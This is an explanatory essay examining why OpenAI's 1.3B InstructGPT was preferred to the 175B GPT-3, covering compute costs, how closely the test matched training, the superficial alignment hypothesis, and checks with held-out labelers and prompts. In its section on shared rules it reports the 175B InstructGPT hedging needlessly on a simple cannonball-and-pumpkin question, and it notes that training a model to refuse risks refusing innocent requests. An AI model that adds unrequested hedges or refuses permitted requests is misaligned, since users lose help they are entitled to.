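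The exchange rate can also change with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute rather than a single number, because some improvements to pretraining help large models more than small ones. The same may be true of fine-tuning. If so, a rate measured between 1.3B and 175B models wouldn't apply to a company starting with a 175B model.

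A direct test of the trade-off would divide a fixed total budget in different ways. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) did this for pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters. At small budgets, spending a large share on pretraining worked best, since more reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose. The study measured how often the models solved problems on the first attempt, not what labelers preferred, and its largest model was about half the size of the small InstructGPT. But the pattern gives some support to OpenAI's view that a developer with a large pretrained model should spend more on what comes after pretraining.

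### The 6B models that helped train the small one

OpenAI used a 6B value function as well as the 6B reward model to train the 1.3B InstructGPT. The value function estimates, partway through a response, what score the response is likely to get. PPO compares these estimates with the actual score to determine which token choices turned out better or worse than expected.

Ouyang and colleagues chose this arrangement because training 175B reward models was sometimes unstable, and using them would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. Using the same two 6B models at every size also made it easier to see the effect of InstructGPT's own size. The largest InstructGPT therefore learned from a reward model about 29 times smaller than itself.

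Training the small InstructGPT took more compute than its size suggests. OpenAI had to pretrain a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 before it could make the reward model, and the value function started as a copy of the reward model. Counting that pretraining raises the total from 1.3 to 7.3 billion parameters' worth, which is about 1/24 of GPT-3's pretraining compute rather than 1/135. Running the small model takes no extra compute, because a user doesn't need the reward model or the value function.

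The larger reward model's effect on the small InstructGPT's answers is harder to estimate, because OpenAI used only 6B reward models in the paper. In their work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size made it about 1.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting labelers' choices. Going from 1.3B to 6B is slightly more than two doublings, which suggests an improvement of about 4 points. That would help, but their 1.3B summarization model beat a supervised model ten times its size with only a 1.3B reward model and a 1.3B value function. The larger reward model probably isn't the main reason for the InstructGPT result.

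### How much of the credit belongs to reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues credit RLHF in particular with improving helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size. But InstructGPT also learned from demonstrations, and the 1.3B SFT model learned only from demonstrations. If the SFT model also beat the 175B GPT-3, a 1.3B model didn't need reinforcement learning to do so.

Davidson and colleagues' reading of the chart suggests that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations was enough to put the 1.3B model ahead of the 175B GPT-3. Their 30-fold figure for SFT matches the ratio between 175B and 6B, which implies that the 6B SFT model beat the 175B GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prefix. Their figure for the prefix implies that a 1.3B GPT-3 with the prefix beat the 175B GPT-3 without it. Since SFT generally did better than the prefix, the 1.3B SFT model probably beat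 the 175B GPT-3 without the prefix too. For the 175B model, SFT took 0.13% as much compute as pretraining.

Reinforcement learning still added a good deal. At 175B, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons. Davidson and colleagues' 130-fold figure for RLHF also implies that the 1.3B InstructGPT did better than the 175B SFT model. If they read the chart correctly, this is better evidence for the value of feedback than the comparison with GPT-3, because the larger model had also learned to follow instructions, which makes the comparison a fairer test of size.

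But InstructGPT also had more human data than the SFT model, because it was trained using labelers' rankings on 33,000 prompts. OpenAI didn't test what would have happened if labelers had spent those hours writing more demonstrations. The SFT model also went through the demonstrations 16 times, whereas InstructGPT started reinforcement learning from a separate version that had gone through them only twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. The 73.4% therefore reflects the extra data and the different starting point as well as reinforcement learning.

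## The view that the test favoured the model trained for it

Labelers preferred the small InstructGPT, but that may not mean it was the better model, because the test resembled InstructGPT's training much more than GPT-3's. Distribution match is the degree to which a test's prompts, judges and rules resemble those used in training. A close match could help a small model beat a much larger one without making it better in general.

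OpenAI's own researchers made much of the case for this view. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they write that prompts designed for InstructGPT are likely to "disadvantage the GPT-3 baselines". Customers had submitted the test prompts to an early version of InstructGPT, and people adjust their wording to the model they are using.

Two sample prompts in the paper ask for roughly the same thing in different ways. The one for InstructGPT tells it to summarize a text for a second-grade student. The one for GPT-3 describes a parent whose second grader has asked what a passage means, gives the passage, and breaks off just as the parent is about to explain it in plain terms, so the most likely continuation is a simple summary. In the main test, GPT-3 had to respond to prompts that customers had written for InstructGPT, so OpenAI also ran a second test with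 prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

### What training and test shared

| | InstructGPT's training | The main test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Customers using an early InstructGPT, plus prompts written by labelers | Other customers using an early InstructGPT |
| Mix of uses | 45.6% open-ended generation and 11.2% brainstorming in the ranking data | Probably similar, since the source was the same |
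| People judging | OpenAI's team of about 40 labelers | The same team |
| Authors of the rules | OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers |
| Basis for choosing between versions | Reward-model scores and labelers' ratings | Labelers' preferences |

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training, but a new customer who wants a product description is asking for something many customers in the training data also wanted.

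The SFT models, which OpenAI trained on labelers' demonstrations, got worse at predicting demonstrations they hadn't seen after one pass through the data, which is usually a sign to stop training. OpenAI trained them for 16 passes because reward-model scores and labelers' ratings kept improving, and it chose the final SFT models by reward-model score. The reward model had learned from the labelers' rankings, so OpenAI was choosing the versions its labelers would probably like best.

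The ordinary GPT-3 went through no such selection, though GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix did to a small extent. Two researchers each wrote two prefixes, and OpenAI used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

Shared rules can also affect the answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B InstructGPT produced an answer saying that nobody could predict this accurately, then listing outcomes from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their telling labelers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. If labelers still rewarded it during the test, they would have been more forgiving of a fault that their own rankings had helped to create. InstructGPT's answer was still better in this case, since GPT-3's answer was that a pumpkin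 is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in.

The rules changed in only one important way, from putting helpfulness first in training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAI considered the later order closer to what it cared about, but didn't use it in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. The right amount of refusal depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests.

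This mismatch probably worked slightly against InstructGPT. The reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that did what the user asked, including some that the final judges were told to mark down. GPT-3 was less likely to carry out a harmful request because it was less likely to carry out any request. But labelers marked only about 7% of the ranking prompts as sensitive, so the mismatch can't have affected many comparisons.

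### GPT-3 trained on academic tasks

The best evidence for this view comes from the copies of the 175B GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on FLAN and T0. Both collections consist of academic tasks, such as classifying a text or answering a question about it, with an instruction added to each task. These models had the same size and original training as the largest InstructGPT and had also learned to follow instructions. They differed from it in which instructions and whose answers they had learned from.

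The FLAN dataset has about 1.2 million examples. T0 has 96 million, from which OpenAI took a sample of about a million to make the two comparable. OpenAI saved versions of each model during training and picked the ones that its reward model scored highest on customers' prompts. Both chosen versions had been trained on 896,000 examples. This selection partly fitted the FLAN and T0 models to the test, because the reward model was trained on the preferences of OpenAI's labelers.

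They still did poorly on customers' prompts. Labelers rated their outputs higher than GPT-3's, about the same as those of GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix, and lower than the SFT model's. In the paper's introduction, Ouyang and colleagues call them "slightly worse" than the SFT model, which understates the difference, since labelers preferred the SFT model in about seven out of ten comparisons.

The SFT model learned from fewer than 13,000 prompts, about a seventieth as many examples as the FLAN model saw. Even counting all 16 of its passes through the demonstrations, the SFT model trained on less than a quarter as many examples. GPT-3 still improved more from this smaller amount of training, which used the right kind of instruction.

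Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix, which was about level with the FLAN and T0 models. The small InstructGPT would therefore probably have beaten those models too, although the published results don't include that comparison. If so, a model more than 100 times larger would have lost to it despite extensive training on instructions from academic tasks.

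Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. The first is that researchers build public datasets around tasks a computer can grade, especially classification and question answering. Those two uses made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model can become very good at labeling film reviews as positive or negative without learning to write an advertisement.

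The other reason Ouyang and colleagues give is that public datasets are hard to make as varied as real users' requests. A customer may want rap lyrics based on a news article, or driving directions rewritten as numbered steps, and a standard academic task is unlikely to resemble either.

A third possibility, which the experiment can't separate from these two, is that labelers preferred the SFT model partly because it wrote in the style they had learned to use themselves. The model learned from answers written by OpenAI's labelers, and labelers from the same team judged the outputs, whereas the answers in FLAN and T0 came from academic datasets. This might matter more than it first appears, because labelers had also written most of the SFT model's training prompts, which made the model a closer match to them than to the customers.

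That imbalance also complicates the comparison between InstructGPT and the SFT model. Reinforcement learning used only customers' prompts, so some of InstructGPT's lead may come from extra practice on requests like those in the test rather than from learning through feedback.

### An academic test that InstructGPT lost

If training on the right kind of task gave InstructGPT its advantage, it should lose that advantage on a test that matches another model's training. Wang, Mishra and colleagues reported such a result in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a few months after OpenAI's. Their 88 contributors supplied 1,616 language tasks, each with a written definition and several worked examples. They then trained Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model based on Google's T5, on 757 of the tasks and tested it on 119 English tasks excluded from training.

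The held-back tasks belonged to categories that Tk-Instruct was not trained on, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or working out which noun a pronoun refers to. Its training also excluded any task that came from the same dataset as a test task. Every model received the task's definition and two worked examples, the same format used to train Tk-Instruct.

Wang and colleagues measured performance with ROUGE-L, which scores an output from 0 to 100 by how closely its words and their order match a reference answer.

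| Model | Parameters | Training to follow instructions | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11B | None | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11B | Academic tasks in another style | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | None | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175B | OpenAI's human data | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11B | Academic tasks in the test's style | 62.0 |

Tk-Instruct, which was trained on academic tasks without any human rankings or reinforcement learning, beat a model 16 times its size by nearly 10 points on such tasks. InstructGPT, which was trained on customers' prompts, likewise beat a much larger model on customers' prompts. Since a small model can beat a much larger one when its training better matches the test, such a result is weak evidence for human feedback in particular.

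ROUGE-L penalizes a correct answer worded differently from the reference, and most of the tasks call for short outputs, so a model that tends to write full sentences could lose points for style. This probably doesn't explain the result, because Wang and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare several models' answers with the reference answers, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.998 with the ROUGE-L scores. The crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference 77% of the time.

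A bigger problem is that this test used text-davinci-001, a version of InstructGPT available to customers through the API, rather than one of the models in OpenAI's paper. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, describe that version as trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, which makes it closer to OpenAI's SFT model than to the models trained with PPO. The 175B PPO-ptx model might have scored differently.

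Tk-Instruct and InstructGPT come from different base models, but *Self-Instruct* also provides a cleaner comparison. Wang and colleagues trained the 175B GPT-3 itself on 50,000 examples from the Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks and tested it on the same 119 held-back tasks, this time giving the models only the definitions. The newly trained GPT-3 scored 49.5, against 40.8 for text-davinci-001. They attribute the advantage of training on these tasks to the similar style and formatting of the instructions in the training and test tasks.

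The same experiment shows that the division between academic and customer tasks doesn't fully explain the scores. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from T0's data, and that model scored 37.9, slightly below text-davinci-001. T0's data and the test both consist of academic tasks, yet OpenAI's data prepared GPT-3 slightly better for the test. In the earlier experiment, T0 itself had barely beaten the untrained T5, which the researchers attributed to the different style of T0's instructions.

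InstructGPT's training therefore carried over to other kinds of tasks to some extent. In the earlier experiment, it scored 7 points higher than GPT-3 on tasks that look nothing like most customers' requests, and a match between its training data and those requests wouldn't alone predict that gain. OpenAI hasn't released the training data, though, so *Super-NaturalInstructions* couldn't rule out that the data included some of its test tasks.

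Their experiments also support OpenAI's point about variety. A 3-billion-parameter model's scores stopped improving once each training task had about 64 examples, but kept rising as they added tasks. A smaller T5 model trained on 757 tasks scored about the same as the 3-billion-parameter one trained on 128 (48.0 and 48.4). By their count, FLAN covers 62 tasks, so the 896,000 examples in OpenAI's experiment average more than 14,000 per task. This may be why the FLAN model's reward-model score levelled off after about 400,000 examples.

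### Why a close match may be the point

A defender of OpenAI could accept all of this and reply that the purpose of this kind of training is to match the users' tasks. Customers were paying for help with stories, advertisements and lists of ideas, and OpenAI trained a model to provide it. GPT-3 lost because it had been trained for something else, but that didn't make it any more useful to those customers. The FLAN and T0 results support this defence, because they show that OpenAI couldn't have got the same improvement from free public data.

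On this account, the match between training and test is a fault only when people treat the result as general. Ouyang and colleagues mostly avoid doing so. They say their goal is to show that the method can align a model with a particular group of people for a particular application, and that the broadest instruction-following model would learn from both customers' requests and academic tasks. The result supports the claim that human feedback made a small model more useful for requests like those in the test, but not the claim that feedback is worth a hundredfold increase in size, because results with Tk-Instruct show that the winner can change with the tasks.

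The reply is more convincing about the prompts than about the judges. OpenAI had good reason to train on customers' requests, since it wanted to serve those customers, but the labelers weren't the customers. If InstructGPT learned to please about 40 contractors in ways that other people wouldn't care about, it would do well on OpenAI's test without being more useful to customers. OpenAI recognized this risk and also hired labelers who had produced none of the training data to judge the models.

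## The view that GPT-3 had the ability and was badly asked

GPT-3's loss to a much smaller model at writing stories and product descriptions is surprising, even on prompts that suited InstructGPT. One explanation is that GPT-3 could already do much of what customers wanted, but often didn't when asked plainly. On this view, InstructGPT's training was mostly what researchers call elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has.

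OpenAI expressed this view when it said that the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the training could teach the model little that was new compared with pretraining, because it used less than 2% as much compute and data.

That reason is weaker than it looks, because training on this scale might still teach a model the few things labelers cared about, even though it can't teach as much as pretraining did. The way GPT-3 failed is better evidence for this view.

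### Losing by not attempting the task

When GPT-3 answers a request with more requests, as it did with the serendipity prompt, the output fails even if the model could have done the task. A labeler will probably prefer a mediocre attempt. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which large pretrained models did well on benchmarks but often failed to follow explicit instructions.

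A small model can beat a much better writer this way. Suppose that the small model always attempts the task, that GPT-3 attempts it on a share a of prompts, and that GPT-3 wins a share q of the comparisons in which it makes an attempt. Then:

$$\text{small model's win rate} = 1 - aq$$

If GPT-3 won 80% of the comparisons in which it attempted the task and lost all the others, it would lose overall if it attempted fewer than 62.5% of the tasks. In this hypothetical case, it could be better at the work and still lose most comparisons.

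The labelers' yes-or-no judgments fit this explanation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers judged that InstructGPT missed the instruction less often than GPT-3, more often obeyed explicit constraints such as a two-paragraph limit, and produced outputs more suitable for a customer assistant. A model doesn't need to know more about the world to do better on any of these.

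The labelers' judgments about made-up facts support this view less clearly. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. The prompt contained the facts GPT-3 needed, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the errors well. But a model that attempts a summary and adds false details has identified the task correctly and still done it badly.

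These judgments pool the three model sizes. A chart in an appendix shows each size separately, but Ouyang and colleagues don't give the values in the text.

### Signs of ability in GPT-3's failures

One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The recipe stops after the cook sprinkles cheese over the dish, before it is baked. GPT-3 added the missing step, which was to bake it uncovered at 350° for 20–25 minutes, or until the zucchini is tender and the cheese has melted. Though useless as a shopping list, this is a sensible way to finish the recipe.

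InstructGPT also began with the baking step, then listed ten items. It made up most of the quantities, including eight zucchini and a pound of beef, and one item was a cup of chopped zucchini pulp, which the cook is supposed to scoop out of the zucchini. The labeler's demonstration just listed the nine ingredients. InstructGPT's answer is better than GPT-3's because a shopper could use it, though the training hadn't fully stopped the model from continuing the recipe.

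Samples in other languages are stronger evidence for elicitation. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, all in French. InstructGPT wrote the story in French. OpenAI's fine-tuning data was almost entirely in English, so the model must have learned nearly all of its French in pretraining. When the request was in Swedish, GPT-3 again wrote more assignments in Swedish. InstructGPT followed the request but wrote the story mostly in English, leaving the Swedish word for "frog" untranslated in places.

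OpenAI picked the French and Swedish prompts to show instruction following in other languages. The samples don't prove that GPT-3 could have written the shopping list or the frog story with a different prompt. Ouyang and colleagues do claim that, for other languages and questions about computer code, GPT-3 "can perform these tasks but requires more careful prompting".

In *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rpglover64 (2023) asked what fine-tuning does to GPT-3. A user called Jozdien replied that the base model can already follow instructions, but the ability is "veiled" behind a more general interface. But in Jozdien's own example, the base model started repeating itself and inventing new questions after a few lines.

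### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues generalized this idea to language models as the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for that later training.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested this in *LIMA* (2023) by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 prompts with responses. They took 750 of these pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an academic collection. The prompts varied widely, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant. They used no human rankings or reinforcement learning.

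Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts, and could say that neither response was significantly better.

| LIMA's opponent | LIMA's response preferred or judged equal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% |

DaVinci003 is a later OpenAI model trained with human feedback, so LIMA's 65% against it is the result most relevant to InstructGPT. But the two started from different base models, so some of LIMA's advantage may come from LLaMA. Zhou and colleagues also trained a copy of the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples from another dataset, which allows a fairer comparison. The crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA to that model.

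LIMA was trained on only a thousand examples, but their responses were long. The averages that Zhou and colleagues give for each source imply a total of about 685,000 tokens, compared with roughly 620,000 in OpenAI's demonstrations. LIMA therefore had about as much text to imitate as OpenAI's SFT models, though from far fewer prompts. Unlike InstructGPT, it was trained without labelers' rankings.

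A smaller experiment supports the hypothesis more directly. LIMA's training data contained no multi-turn conversations, and in ten test chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed on only 1 of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues are hardly enough to teach a model how conversation works, so LLaMA had probably learned most of that already.

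The test prompts also resembled the training prompts to some extent, a similarity that had helped InstructGPT. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the test prompts and 200 of the training prompts. They divided the work between two groups, but acknowledge that contact between the groups led to some shared assumptions.

### Whether the gain is only style

LIMA's main results are preference ratings, which may reflect style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tests with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples of math problems, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy rose by about the same factor each time the number of examples doubled, a pattern called a power law.

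The researchers then used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors largely disappeared after the models trained on 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as they trained on thousands more.

They also trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 math problems. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's own instructions to judges, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24%. On questions that took several steps, GPT-4o did favor the more accurate model. Human judges might have paid more attention to the wrong answers, but the math result shows that a preference for style can strongly favor the less accurate model.

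Another experiment, on news events from after Llama 3's pretraining, is harder to interpret. Raghavendra and colleagues described each event in the prompt and asked a question that also required one further fact. The base model got 34% right, a copy trained on LIMA's examples 48%, and a copy trained on multi-step questions 71%. The researchers conclude that training improved the model's ability to use new knowledge. But the base model also got only 49% right on simpler questions whose answers were in the description, so it seems to have failed at answering as well as at reasoning, as a believer in elicitation would expect.

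Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the gain is superficial. They trained Llama 2 base models to imitate Llama 2-Chat, the version Meta had trained to follow instructions, but changed only the final output layer. That layer turns the result of the earlier layers' processing into a score for each possible next token, so training it can change which words the model tends to choose but not how the earlier layers process the text.

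The new output layer was enough to match the chat models on tests of toxic and harmful responses. It recovered an average of 78% of their gain in truthfulness and 58% of their gain on GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy, 7B | GSM8K accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base model trained on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
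| Llama 2-Chat | 23.0% | 32.4% |

One problem was to find the total cost of three kinds of pastry, bought by the dozen. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it worked step by step and got all three subtotals right, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Llama 2-Chat got the right total. Choosing different words was enough to make the model use a better method, but not to make it apply that method reliably. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work suggested.

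These disagreements depend partly on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that avoids the distinction between style and knowledge. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, the complexity is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target using the model:

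$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or parameter changes, all compressed. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program that works, so the researchers looked for short ones. The base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%.

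Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that their definition answers both critics. Accuracy kept rising with more examples in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, but this may mean that a higher score needs a lot of added information even though a good one needs little. They also found that retraining the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did, is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so its failure to recover the whole gain doesn't show that the rest of the gain is deep.

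Their comparison of training stages gives the elicitation view its clearest support. They found that pretraining made the ability accessible and that later training made it much easier to access. With a randomly initialized 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, no program they tried scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. With the pretrained model, the best score was 67.6%, but it took a program of about 600 kilobytes. Once the developers had trained the model further, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference.

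Later training also raised the best scores. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. The developers had included training data for this test, which may explain part of both effects.

These experiments all used base models newer than GPT-3. Their pretraining text may well include conversations with chatbots, which would make the models easier to turn into assistants. The experiments still suggest that elicitation explains gains in tone, format and attempting the right task better than it explains gains in multi-step reasoning. Those first three matter a great deal in the open-ended writing that customers often asked for, and customers' prompts seldom required multi-step reasoning.

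### How this differs from the efficiency view

The training could have been cheap and also have unlocked existing abilities. Scale AI (2022), which supplied some of OpenAI's labelers, made both points in its write-up of a talk with Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's first author. It reported Ouyang's explanation that spending money on human feedback could make more sense than spending it on compute, and wrote in the next heading that alignment can "unlock" a model's capabilities. If the model already had the abilities, that would help explain why so little training was enough.

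On the efficiency view, feedback improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size would have. On the elicitation view, the 175B GPT-3 already had more ability than the 1.3B InstructGPT, and the comparison measured how poorly plain requests brought it out. If so, InstructGPT's lead should shrink as people get better at prompting. It did shrink when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a few-shot prefix, and *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that prompts with examples and hints about content can get base models to answer much as fine-tuned ones do.

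The elicitation view also implies that labelers should prefer the larger model once both models attempt the task. But if Davidson and colleagues read OpenAI's chart correctly, labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT even to the 175B SFT model, which can't have lost mainly because it treated requests as text to continue.

A defender could reply that training on demonstrations brought out only part of the large model's ability, and that training on the labelers' rankings would bring out more. The 175B InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model is consistent with this, but equally consistent with the rankings having taught the model something new about what labelers like. Unless the defender says in advance how much training counts as bringing out an ability the model already had, any improvement from fine-tuning could be explained that way.

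## Whether the preference holds with other labelers and other prompts

If the small InstructGPT won mainly because the test resembled its training, its lead should shrink when different people judge the outputs or the prompts come from a different source. OpenAI tested both possibilities by hiring labelers who had produced none of the training data and by repeating the evaluation on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

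*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* presents the results in four charts, one for each combination of labelers and prompts. Like the main chart, all four show win rates against the 175B SFT model. The text again describes the outcomes in words rather than percentages.

| Labelers | Prompts written for | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | InstructGPT | InstructGPT preferred (the main test) |
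| Held-out | InstructGPT | Preferred at about the same rate |
| Training | GPT-3 | No significant change, but larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse |
| Held-out | GPT-3 | Covered by the same statement |

### Labelers who produced no training data

The held-out labelers came from the same two companies as the training labelers, Upwork and Scale AI, but OpenAI didn't give them the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers did. Ouyang and colleagues write that these labelers still judged all the InstructGPT models to be much better than the GPT-3 baselines. That presumably includes the 1.3B model compared with the 175B GPT-3, although the statement doesn't mention that pair specifically.

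The result is more informative because it comes from labelers who had not taken the screening test. OpenAI had chosen its training labelers partly because their rankings of outputs agreed with its researchers' rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Labelers selected this way might share the researchers' tastes to an unusual degree, and InstructGPT might have learned to please only people like them. If so, unscreened labelers should have liked it less.

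The result also weakens the suspicion that labelers favored a style they had learned to write in. The training team wrote the demonstrations that InstructGPT first learned from, but the held-out labelers, who wrote none of them, still preferred its answers.

Held-out labelers agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, and training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite the earlier project on summaries, in which researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time.

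Oddly, the unscreened labelers agreed with each other more often than the training labelers did. The 4.7-point gap is too large to be sampling error, since the two margins combine to about 2 points. One possible reason is that the groups judged different comparisons. Most of the ranking data used in training came from SFT models, whose outputs tend to resemble each other, while an evaluation that includes GPT-3 has more outputs that are clearly worse. If the training labelers' figure comes partly from the ranking data, their comparisons were harder to judge.

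Neither figure shows how often held-out labelers agreed with training labelers. Labelers could agree with others in their own group even if the two groups had different preferences. The evidence that the groups had the same preferences is that InstructGPT's win rates were similar with both, but those rates are averages over many prompts. The groups could have favored InstructGPT equally often but on different prompts, though nothing in the paper suggests that they did.

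### Predicting the choices of unfamiliar labelers

OpenAI's other test of the labelers' influence examined the reward model, through which their rankings shaped InstructGPT during reinforcement learning. The researchers divided the training labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of ranking data. They trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings of four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. They ran the experiment with three random seeds because chance affects the outcome of training.

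The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their own training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and the choices of the left-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over chance when predicting unfamiliar labelers. An appendix to the paper gives the higher number as the accuracy for predictions between groups, but this looks like a slip, because a model shouldn't predict unfamiliar labelers better than the ones it learned from.

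The reward model correctly predicted new labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. Two training labelers chose the same output about 73% of the time, so if the comparisons were about equally hard, the model predicted a new labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler's choice would have. If it had mostly learned the quirks of a few prolific labelers, its accuracy should have dropped much further with new ones.

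The reward models in this experiment only scored existing outputs, but PPO can exaggerate a quirk that hardly affects a reward model's accuracy on ordinary outputs. The held-out labelers help to fill this gap because they judged the finished InstructGPT models and could have disliked an exaggerated quirk.

The held-out labelers also had not been screened, whereas all five groups in the reward-model experiment had passed the same screening. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that InstructGPT was preferred because it fit the personal tastes of about 40 people.

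### What the new judges had in common with the old ones

Labelers can also share a preference because they follow the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe one set of instructions for the final evaluations on customers' prompts and write that all their labelers used the same labeling page. The held-out labelers therefore probably worked from the same instructions as the training team, although Ouyang and colleagues don't say so when they describe how OpenAI hired them.

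Those instructions settled many questions that people might otherwise have answered differently. Labelers were not to assume that "the president" meant the American president or that "football" meant American football. A polite reply to an email shouldn't include an invented reason for declining, but a letter to Socrates could include any invented details it needed. When a user's request was too confusing, asking for clarification counted as helpful.

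A customer might disagree with any of these. Someone who wants a quick draft may like an email with an invented excuse, since it is easy to edit, and may be annoyed by a request for clarification. But a new labeler who follows the rules will still side with the old labelers. The rules also seem to have been easy to follow, since all 19 labelers who responded to a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do.

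Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this influence and call for more study of how different instructions and page designs affect the data. They could have tested it directly by including a group of judges who received no instructions.

Like the labelers who produced the training data, the held-out labelers were paid contractors who hadn't written the prompts. Customers would be the obvious judges of whether a model is useful to them, but their reported preference for InstructGPT was based on the updated API models, so it doesn't show what they would have thought of the paper's 1.3B model.

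In its post, OpenAI concludes that the models haven't "solely overfit" to the training labelers' preferences, but says more work is needed on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

### Prompts written for GPT-3

Prompts that customers had worded to suit GPT-3 are a harder test for InstructGPT, because they should reduce or even reverse GPT-3's disadvantage.

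Ouyang and colleagues illustrate customers' prompts with invented examples. One for InstructGPT asks for a short story about a bear who makes friends with a seal, while one for GPT-3 is the start of a story. Someone asks Casey what he is doing, Casey is startled, and the text stops in the middle of the next sentence.

On the GPT-3 prompts, the researchers found that their results "do not change significantly", except that the larger PPO-ptx models performed slightly worse. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that InstructGPT didn't win only because the test matched its training. Earlier comparisons with models trained on FLAN, T0 and the tasks behind Tk-Instruct had shown how much a model can gain from familiar prompts. The GPT-3 prompts gave GPT-3 at least part of that advantage, and labelers still preferred InstructGPT.

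The evidence also counts against the simplest form of the elicitation view, which is that GPT-3 lost mainly because it didn't recognize instructions as instructions. If that were right, GPT-3 should have done much better on prompts that contained few instructions.

The slightly worse performance of the larger PPO-ptx models could mean that they did worse than on InstructGPT prompts or worse than the models trained with PPO alone. Their win rate could also have fallen because the 175B SFT model they were compared with did better. The 1.3B model isn't one of the larger sizes, so the exception doesn't directly affect the main result. But if the 175B InstructGPT's lead shrank when the prompts changed, some of its original lead probably came from the match between its training prompts and the original test prompts.

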